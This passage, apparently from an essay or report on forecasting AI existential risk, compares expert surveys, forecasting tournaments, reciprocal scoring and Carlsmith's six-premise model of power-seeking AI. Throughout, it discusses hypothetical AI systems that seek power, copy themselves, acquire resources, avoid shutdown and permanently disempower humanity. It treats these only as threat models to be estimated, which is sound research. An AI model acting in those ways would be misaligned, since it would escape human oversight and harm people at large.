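
### All tasks and all occupations

Researchers contradict one another, as groups, much more dramatically when they predict dates. AI Impacts asks some of them when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, from reading the scan to closing the wound, they can do the surgeon's job. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. These are the years by which the combined forecasts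 reach a 50 per cent chance:

| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. They point out that respondents asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about jobs first made predictions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well make complete automation seem remote. But neither difference could justify a delay of half a century or more, and respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups can't have held very different views beforehand.

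A smaller change to the question also affects the predicted date. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, while others gave the probability that machines would do so within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023, those who named a year put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds a similar muddle in the answers about what happens next. The median researcher gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after it had overtaken them at every task. He replies that a machine with a completely different design that beats people at everything won't do so by only a small margin. This overstates the case a little, since "vastly" is a strong word and a machine could overtake people at every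 task by a narrow margin. Even so, the researchers do not seem to have based their answers on a single coherent picture of the future.

A change of wording can move these researchers' guesses at the date of human-level AI by half a century, and that date is arguably easier to think about than the technology's consequences for the species. Their guesses about extinction are therefore too unreliable to support an argument that depends on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. This doesn't show whether either figure is too high or too low.

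Grace and colleagues accept much of this. AI researchers are experts in AI, they write, but may lack general skill at forecasting or knowledge of the politics and economics that will affect the outcome. Some respondents may also write 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller, because they rarely have to estimate the probability of an unlikely event. In the FAQ, Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments will act on somebody's guess anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the surveys have refuted the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. She is right about that, because a survey can directly measure what researchers think.

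### Asking other people

Who is surveyed affects the answer at least as much as how the questions are worded. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 5 per cent from weapons made with nanotechnology, and 19 per cent from any cause. The nanotechnology estimate is much as one would expect, since the field's best-known list of dangers had put the misuse of nanotechnology first.

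Specialists in AI safety give higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 per cent. He also asked about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, and the median was 20 per cent. Neither question specified a time frame, and both covered a much wider range of outcomes than extinction. A survey of leaders in the field in February 2026 found a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

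These people have studied the problem for years, which is a reason to listen to them. But someone who thought the danger negligible would have been unlikely to take a job reducing it, so a high median was likely whatever the true risk. The surveys can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of selection. The audience at Harvard shows how strong selection can be even without professional knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent before the event, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The question had been reworded, however, and the audience chose from bands such as 40 to 60 per cent instead of writing a number.

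*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an MIT study that used a more careful procedure, the Delphi method, for a different event. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The 272 participants needed two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. Some came from a database of authors and conference attendees, but others volunteered or came on a colleague's recommendation, so the sample again favours people who already cared about the harms of AI.

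IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel considered 24 types of risk and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of them. Even with cost-effective countermeasures, five stayed above 10 per cent. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, about a thousandth of annual world output. The five risks included inequality and unemployment, which could meet this definition without killing anyone. The study therefore does not estimate existential risk, and its 10 per cent figure is not comparable to the 10 per cent from AI Impacts.

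Percentages can also mislead when they are shares of respondents rather than probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Ten of them, or 9.7 per cent, chose the most negative option, that AI would have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. The similar figure of 9 per cent in the AI Impacts survey of 2023 is the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. The Cybernews poll did not record probabilities, so the other 93 researchers might each have put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or at 40 per cent.

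## Running forecasting tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments are designed to get more careful answers than surveys. Their organisers pay for accuracy and make forecasters argue with one another. Researchers who take an AI Impacts survey get about $50 however long they think about extinction, and nobody asks them to defend their estimates.

The method comes from political forecasting. In the 2010s the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, funded by the research agency of the US intelligence services, had thousands of volunteers predict elections, wars and economic figures. A few volunteers did much better than the rest, year after year, and became known as superforecasters. Most were generalists with no special knowledge of the countries they made predictions about.

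Short-term forecasts are easy to score because the answers arrive within months. If one forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, another gives it 40, and it rains, the first missed by 0.3 and the second by 0.6. Squaring the misses gives their Brier scores, 0.09 and 0.36, where lower is better. A forecaster who wants the best score on average should report exactly what she believes. But nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until that year, or at all if extinction happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is so slow, and that it is hard to find short-term events that would stand in for the long-term outcome.

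### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts, mostly specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change. They worked through 59 questions in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
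2. Participants joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team read another team's summary of the arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

Participants gave individual forecasts at every stage, and teams never had to agree on a number. This let the organisers see how far apart the two groups were before they met and how much discussion changed their forecasts.

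The organisers awarded prizes for forecasts about dates up to 2030 based on what happened, but needed a different rule for later dates. They also gave prizes for good written reasons, especially those that helped other people to forecast more accurately, so a participant gained nothing by persuading the others of something false. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the danger from biology, but warns that this doesn't make them correct.

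### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

The rule for later dates was reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters into two independent groups and paying each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 2 per cent, a forecast of 3 per cent is off by one point and gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 10 per cent is off by eight points and gets a penalty of 64.

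The worry is that people will guess the popular answer instead of looking for the true one. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same figure. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to be lazy, all three write 0 and win the prize, and none of them gains by working harder.

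If Bob and Charlie know that another player, Anna, always does the work, they can match her answer only by doing it too. This is why the method calls for people with strong track records. But the argument also assumes that everyone believes careful work leads to the same answer. That belief may be reasonable when forecasting next month's vaccination count. For AI in 2100, careful people reach very different answers, so predicting a respected colleague's view may not bring a forecaster closer to the truth.

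Karger and colleagues list other ways the method can fail. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased may copy the bias. She may also ignore a useful fact because she doubts that anyone on the other team has found it, although this is less likely when that team is large. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers should keep team membership secret.

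The paper also reports a test from June 2021, in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group competed for prizes on accuracy, another competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and prizes in the third went to people chosen at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. So people seem to try about as hard under either rule. But every answer was known within four weeks, and the superforecasters whom the second group had to match were good at that kind of question, so the experiment can't show that anyone is good at questions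 about the next eighty years.

The tournament's organisers changed the rule so that participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 1 per cent and the experts' is 4 per cent. One participant believes 10 per cent but predicts medians of 2 and 5. Her squared errors are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Another believes 1 per cent and assumes that everyone agrees with him, so he predicts 1 and 1. His squared errors are 0 and 9, for a total of 9, so he loses even though his own belief is much closer to both medians. Participants could therefore report unpopular beliefs without losing money. The drawback is that no prize depended directly on those beliefs, which are the numbers people quote.

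### What they said about AI

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Their medians for a global catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Both groups thought disaster much less likely in the near future. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters put the chance by 2030 at 0.01 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.0001 per cent for extinction.

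The tournament counted humanity as extinct if AI reduced the population below 5,000. Several teams thought this threshold would be very hard to reach. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that self-sufficient isolated tribes number perhaps ten thousand. An AI that had defeated every army would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good argument against extinction but not against permanent disempowerment, which the tournament did not ask about. Its estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent therefore cover only part of existential risk. They are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts medians for extinction or disempowerment, which were 5 per cent in the 2023 round and 10 per cent in the latest.

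The gap between the groups comes mainly from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. They hold similar views about how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is a little under a fifth of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide.

### Why nobody changed their mind

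Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either experts or superforecasters. The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters judgement, and that the two groups would end up close together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that they did not. Karger and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with people revising their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. They find it easier to explain if people look for support for what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them in their lifetime.

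The tournament's format may be partly to blame for the result. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but produced little after the first couple of weeks. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have spent the time on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of teammates who barely joined in, and one remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. These anecdotes come from only a handful of people, but they make it harder to treat the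 result as the best that informed debate can do.

The groups also differed from the start, as 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists take AI risk unusually seriously, so the tournament had much the same selection problem as the surveys of AI safety specialists. The briefing on AI extinction may also have influenced the forecasts. Four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were exactly 5 per cent, and people who have no firm view tend to stay near any figure they have just read. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent with one form of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another that used a different format and examples. Experts are presumably less easily swayed, but the list probably had some effect on them.

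Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The table gives the median answers from 78 superforecasters and from 21 to 23 AI experts.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
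|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the headline figures because not everyone answered the later survey. Assuming that AGI would arrive, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, but it was still a sixth of the experts' figure, so their doubt that AGI would come soon explained only part of the gap. When the period was extended by a century, the gap narrowed much further, to 3 per cent for the superforecasters against 7 per cent for the experts, so the superforecasters also expected any disaster to take longer once AGI had arrived.

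In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3 per cent, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. But these reciprocal scores do not clearly show which group deserves more trust. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well, and the superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may have already known those opinions, because superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with one another.

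The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks. Despite the superforecasters' doubts, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

In April and May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, this time only on AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. The organisers picked them because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how common either view is.

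Two months of reading, argument and meetings lowered the concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 from about 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030 and matter for the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about 1 point.

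Some made-up figures help explain why the gap would shrink so little. Suppose the concerned group gives "yes" a 30 per cent chance, and would put the risk at 27 per cent after a yes and 17 per cent after a no, which averages out at its present 20 per cent. The sceptics give "yes" a 10 per cent chance, and would put the risk at 1 per cent after a yes and 0.02 per cent after a no, which averages out at about 0.12 per cent. If the true chance of a yes is 20 per cent, midway between the two groups' forecasts, the concerned group will on average end up at 19 per cent and the sceptics at 0.2 per cent. The gap shrinks by about one percentage point, which is close to what the Institute found. A yes by itself would widen the gap to 26 points, because the concerned group would raise its estimate by more points than the sceptics would.

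If both groups had given "yes" the same chance, the expected gap between them would not have shrunk. Each group has already allowed for the answers it expects, so an outsider can expect the groups to converge only when they give those answers different chances. Many people who disagree about 2100 expect much the same events before 2030. Where their short-term forecasts match, the events of the next few years can raise or lower both sides' estimates of the risk without showing which side was right.

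The sceptics and the concerned group came much closer together over a longer period. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would by then have caused extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Part of this agreement must come from asking about a much wider range of outcomes than extinction. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run both projects, discussed the disagreement with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics also expected everything to happen later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2450, compared with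 2045 for the concerned group.

A sceptic can therefore still regard AI as one of the most dangerous things humanity will ever build. Such a sceptic would probably spend money differently, because research on today's systems may be useless to people who face the danger four centuries from now.

### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk on the grounds that they usually beat experts.

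Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. The organisers had asked how well the best systems would score by June 2025 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). They had also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

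| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and the ratios for MMLU and QuALITY were 3.5 and 2.2. Each ratio measures how strongly that result favours the experts. If the three results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But a single burst of progress in language models raised all three scores, so the results are far from independent, and the true figure may not be much above 3 to 1. This is still some evidence that the experts better understood the speed of AI progress, but someone who judges the speed correctly can still misjudge the danger.

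An earlier sign of the same mistake appeared in 2023, when Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, although GPT-4 had already cost around $60 million. The experts had forecast $65 million. However, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as growth exceeds it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. An early count of failed forecasts will therefore make the forecasters who expected less growth look worse.

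The superforecasters' own answers give a rough idea of how far their mistakes should raise their estimate for 2100. When the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, a much larger concession than a few surprising test scores, their median for extinction rose to 1 per cent. The experts in the same survey had given twice that figure without the assumption. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should be more worried than in 2022, but she won't reach the experts' figure unless she also changes her view of what AGI would do.

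The Institute also found no connection between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so neither camp can cite the better forecasters in support of its view. The result also weakens the case for trusting people with high reciprocal scores, who did give lower estimates. However, a modest connection could easily go undetected with 38 questions over three years, and skill at predicting a test score two years ahead may have little to do with skill at judging existential risk.

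More questions will resolve in 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the Institute's plan to check forecasts about nuclear weapons that cause many casualties and about international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030. Researchers will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about 2100, although eight years is only about a tenth of the time between the tournament and 2100.

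### Asking the same people again

The participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so readers cannot infer from the medians what the same people believe in 2026. The Institute therefore set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Every month, the panel surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It publishes a report on each round, according to the copy of its description on Longterm Wiki.

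With a panel, the organisers can compare each person's answers from year to year and see who reacted to events in between. The last two AI Impacts surveys did not follow the same people, so nobody can be sure how much of the rise in the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment came from researchers changing their minds. But people drop out of panels, and if those who find the subject dull leave first, the panel will become more worried on average without anyone having changed their mind.

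The panel also has a new way to deal with questions that have no objective answer. In one of its early surveys, the organisers described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. The organisers asked members to predict what share of the panel would then choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23 per cent for the rapid scenario and 28 per cent for the slow one. This method resembles reciprocal scoring, except that the people whose opinions decide the answer will have lived through the events.

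The figures are easy to misread because a forecast of 23 per cent for "rapid" can reflect two different expectations. A member might expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", or she might expect nearly everyone to agree and think there is a 23 per cent chance that they will all choose it. The figure is the probability of rapid progress only in the second case. The organisers also left out a "none of these" option, so a member who expects less progress than even the slow description allows has to choose "slow".

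For existential risk, the panel would be most useful if it asked the same people every year how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity. The tournament used the same threshold, so its estimates of 2.13 per cent from superforecasters and 12 per cent from experts would give a baseline from before ChatGPT. The answers would still be opinions about an event that nobody has seen. But if the sceptics raised their estimate each time a new system did something they had thought unlikely, they would be learning from events after four months of argument had failed to change their minds.

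## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

People in the forecasting tournaments gave a single probability for the whole catastrophe, so readers could not tell from that number which part of the story a sceptic doubted. A forecaster can make her reasons easier to inspect by splitting the catastrophe into steps, a method forecasters call decomposition. She estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the results.

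Each probability in the chain should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose a guest will miss a wedding only if it snows, the railway cancels her train and she can't find a taxi. Snow has a 10 per cent chance. The railway cancels 5 per cent of trains on an ordinary day but half of them in snow. Taxis are unavailable 5 per cent of the time on an ordinary day, but 60 per cent of the time when it has snowed and the trains have stopped. Her risk is 10% × 50% × 60%, or 3 per cent. The ordinary-day figures for trains and taxis would give 0.025 per cent, which is 120 times too low. In symbols, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the vertical bar means "given".

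### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some work that brings real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, that make plans and carry them out, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith asks whether all of the following will be true by 2070, and estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold.

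1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent). This comes from his own view of AI progress and from research at Open Philanthropy.
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent). His doubt is that collections of specialised tools, with no overall plan or grasp of the wider world, might do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to release (40 per cent). Developers choose systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. On the other hand, training hard against any visible power-seeking may go a long way, and ordinary tests should catch many problems.
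4. Some of the released systems do seek power, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent). Smaller accidents might frighten people into acting first, and companies have good reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone (40 per cent). A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control.
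6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). It might not be if the AI systems went on to create a good future. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit every premise. The total leaves out harm done by people using AI, and any catastrophe in which AI systems don't seek power. He also says he tried to allow for two doubts, that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

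### How far the total moves

Small changes to the steps can together make a large difference to the total. The table shows how the total changes when one step rises by 10 percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | New total if only this step rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. Incentives are strong | 80% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 6.4% |
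| 4. Power-seeking causes great damage | 65% | 5.9% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (only 5 points left to add) |

Changing any one step has little effect on the total, but if all six rise together it becomes 12.7 per cent, and if all six fall by 10 points it becomes 1.6 per cent. Someone with a modest doubt of 10 points either way about each step therefore can't tell a risk of one in eight from one in sixty. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high figures, the total ran from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and on which arguments were fresh in his mind.

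In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note he added to the report gives the new total but no new figures for the steps. He need not have changed any of them much, because raising each of the first five by 15 per cent of its value (from 40 to 46 per cent, for instance) would double the product.

### What has changed since 2021

The first premise has become more plausible. Forecasts of human-level AI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have moved to earlier dates, as have the AI Impacts surveys, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts their central estimates in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of that review, and researchers at the think tank RAND directed and checked the work. But this change alone can't raise Carlsmith's total much, because even if the first premise were certain, the total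 would be 7.9 per cent with the other figures unchanged.

The second premise also looks stronger than it did in 2021. Companies are already building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, so it is harder to argue that the industry will build only narrow tools. The RAND review recommends that governments track how long a task these agents can complete alone.

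On the third premise, Carlsmith had noted that fifty years is a long time to learn to control what an AI system aims at. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, report limited progress. Developers still build systems by fitting enormous numbers of variables to data, so they have no blueprint explaining how a finished system works, and attempts to work it out afterwards have had limited success. If powerful systems arrive in the 2030s, researchers will have much less time than Carlsmith was counting on. A forecaster who becomes more confident about the first premise may therefore have to raise the probability of the third.

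The fourth premise has had a more mixed reception. Carlsmith's argument assumes that a capable planner will usually have reason to want power, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument. If he is right, an important step in the argument is unsupported, though the conclusion could still be true.

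Regulation also bears on this premise, since Carlsmith counted it among the things that might prevent a trillion-dollar failure. The European Union and California have since passed laws on advanced AI, and companies made promises at a summit in Seoul. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these laws and promises call for assessments of large-scale risks but mostly leave the method undefined. These measures go further than what existed in 2021, but they are still far from a working system of control.

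We have the least evidence from actual events about the fifth premise. No AI failure has come near a trillion dollars of damage, so nobody has seen how governments would respond to a failure that large.

### What reviewers and superforecasters made of it

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report, and twelve let it publish their probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent, from Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Half were at 2 per cent or below.

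Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where others joined in, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with his own figures and with those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress.

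| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Engineer | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | no answer | 70% | 98% |
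| Their own total | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

Wallace and the engineer give the same total for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but thinks they would be very dangerous. The engineer expects them to be built by then but thinks people will prevent the first serious failure. If such systems are built, the risk is about 17 per cent on Wallace's figures and about 2.5 per cent on the engineer's.

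The steps also show that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what would follow a disaster. Multiplying the first four figures gives the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith and about 10 per cent for the superforecasters. But Carlsmith puts the chance that such a disaster would lead to an existential catastrophe at 38 per cent, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees little reason to defer to skilled forecasters. Most of it comes from disagreement about whether humanity could still recover control.

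Soares and Carlsmith argued about that point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares's review with Carlsmith's replies. Soares expects few warning incidents that do a trillion dollars of damage, because an AI able to do that much would probably be very close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He says COVID-19 cost about ten trillion dollars, and governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but he notes that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had a large effect on nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that carried on. He concedes that trillion-dollar damage and complete disempowerment may go together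 more often than his 40 per cent estimate implied.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' answers. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far their record on short-term questions carries over to 2070. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

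### Whether long chains push the answer down

Soares thinks that Carlsmith's method tends to give answers that are far too low. A forecaster who is unsure about every step and gives each one about 50 per cent will end up with about 12.5 per cent if there are three steps and 1.6 per cent if there are six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent falls between these, and Soares suspects that it comes mostly from the number of steps. His circle calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from Yudkowsky.

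One cause is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. If companies have released power-seeking systems and the damage has passed a trillion dollars, something must have made that possible, perhaps unexpectedly fast progress or incompetent governments, and it is probably still present. The later steps should then be much more likely than they seem today, just as taxis are harder to find once snow has stopped the trains. Carlsmith agrees in principle, and names fast progress and general incompetence as factors that could link the steps. But he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when AI arrives.

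Another cause is that the chain leaves out routes to the same disaster. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there was little to gain. Carlsmith says in the report that this makes his total a lower bound, but he doubts that such cases make up close to half of the risk.

He had tried to guard against the fallacy. The report's appendix has a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also comes to about 5 per cent, although he admits that by then he was used to thinking in six. He also rewrote the argument in positive terms, as a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replies that the positive version has the same slant, because humanity is safe if even one of the premises fails. He offers a chain that runs the other way. Suppose people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, the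 technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and do so competently. A cautious forecaster might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 per cent. She would then have to conclude that humanity has a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving, although none of her figures looks alarming. (Soares gives them only as an illustration.)

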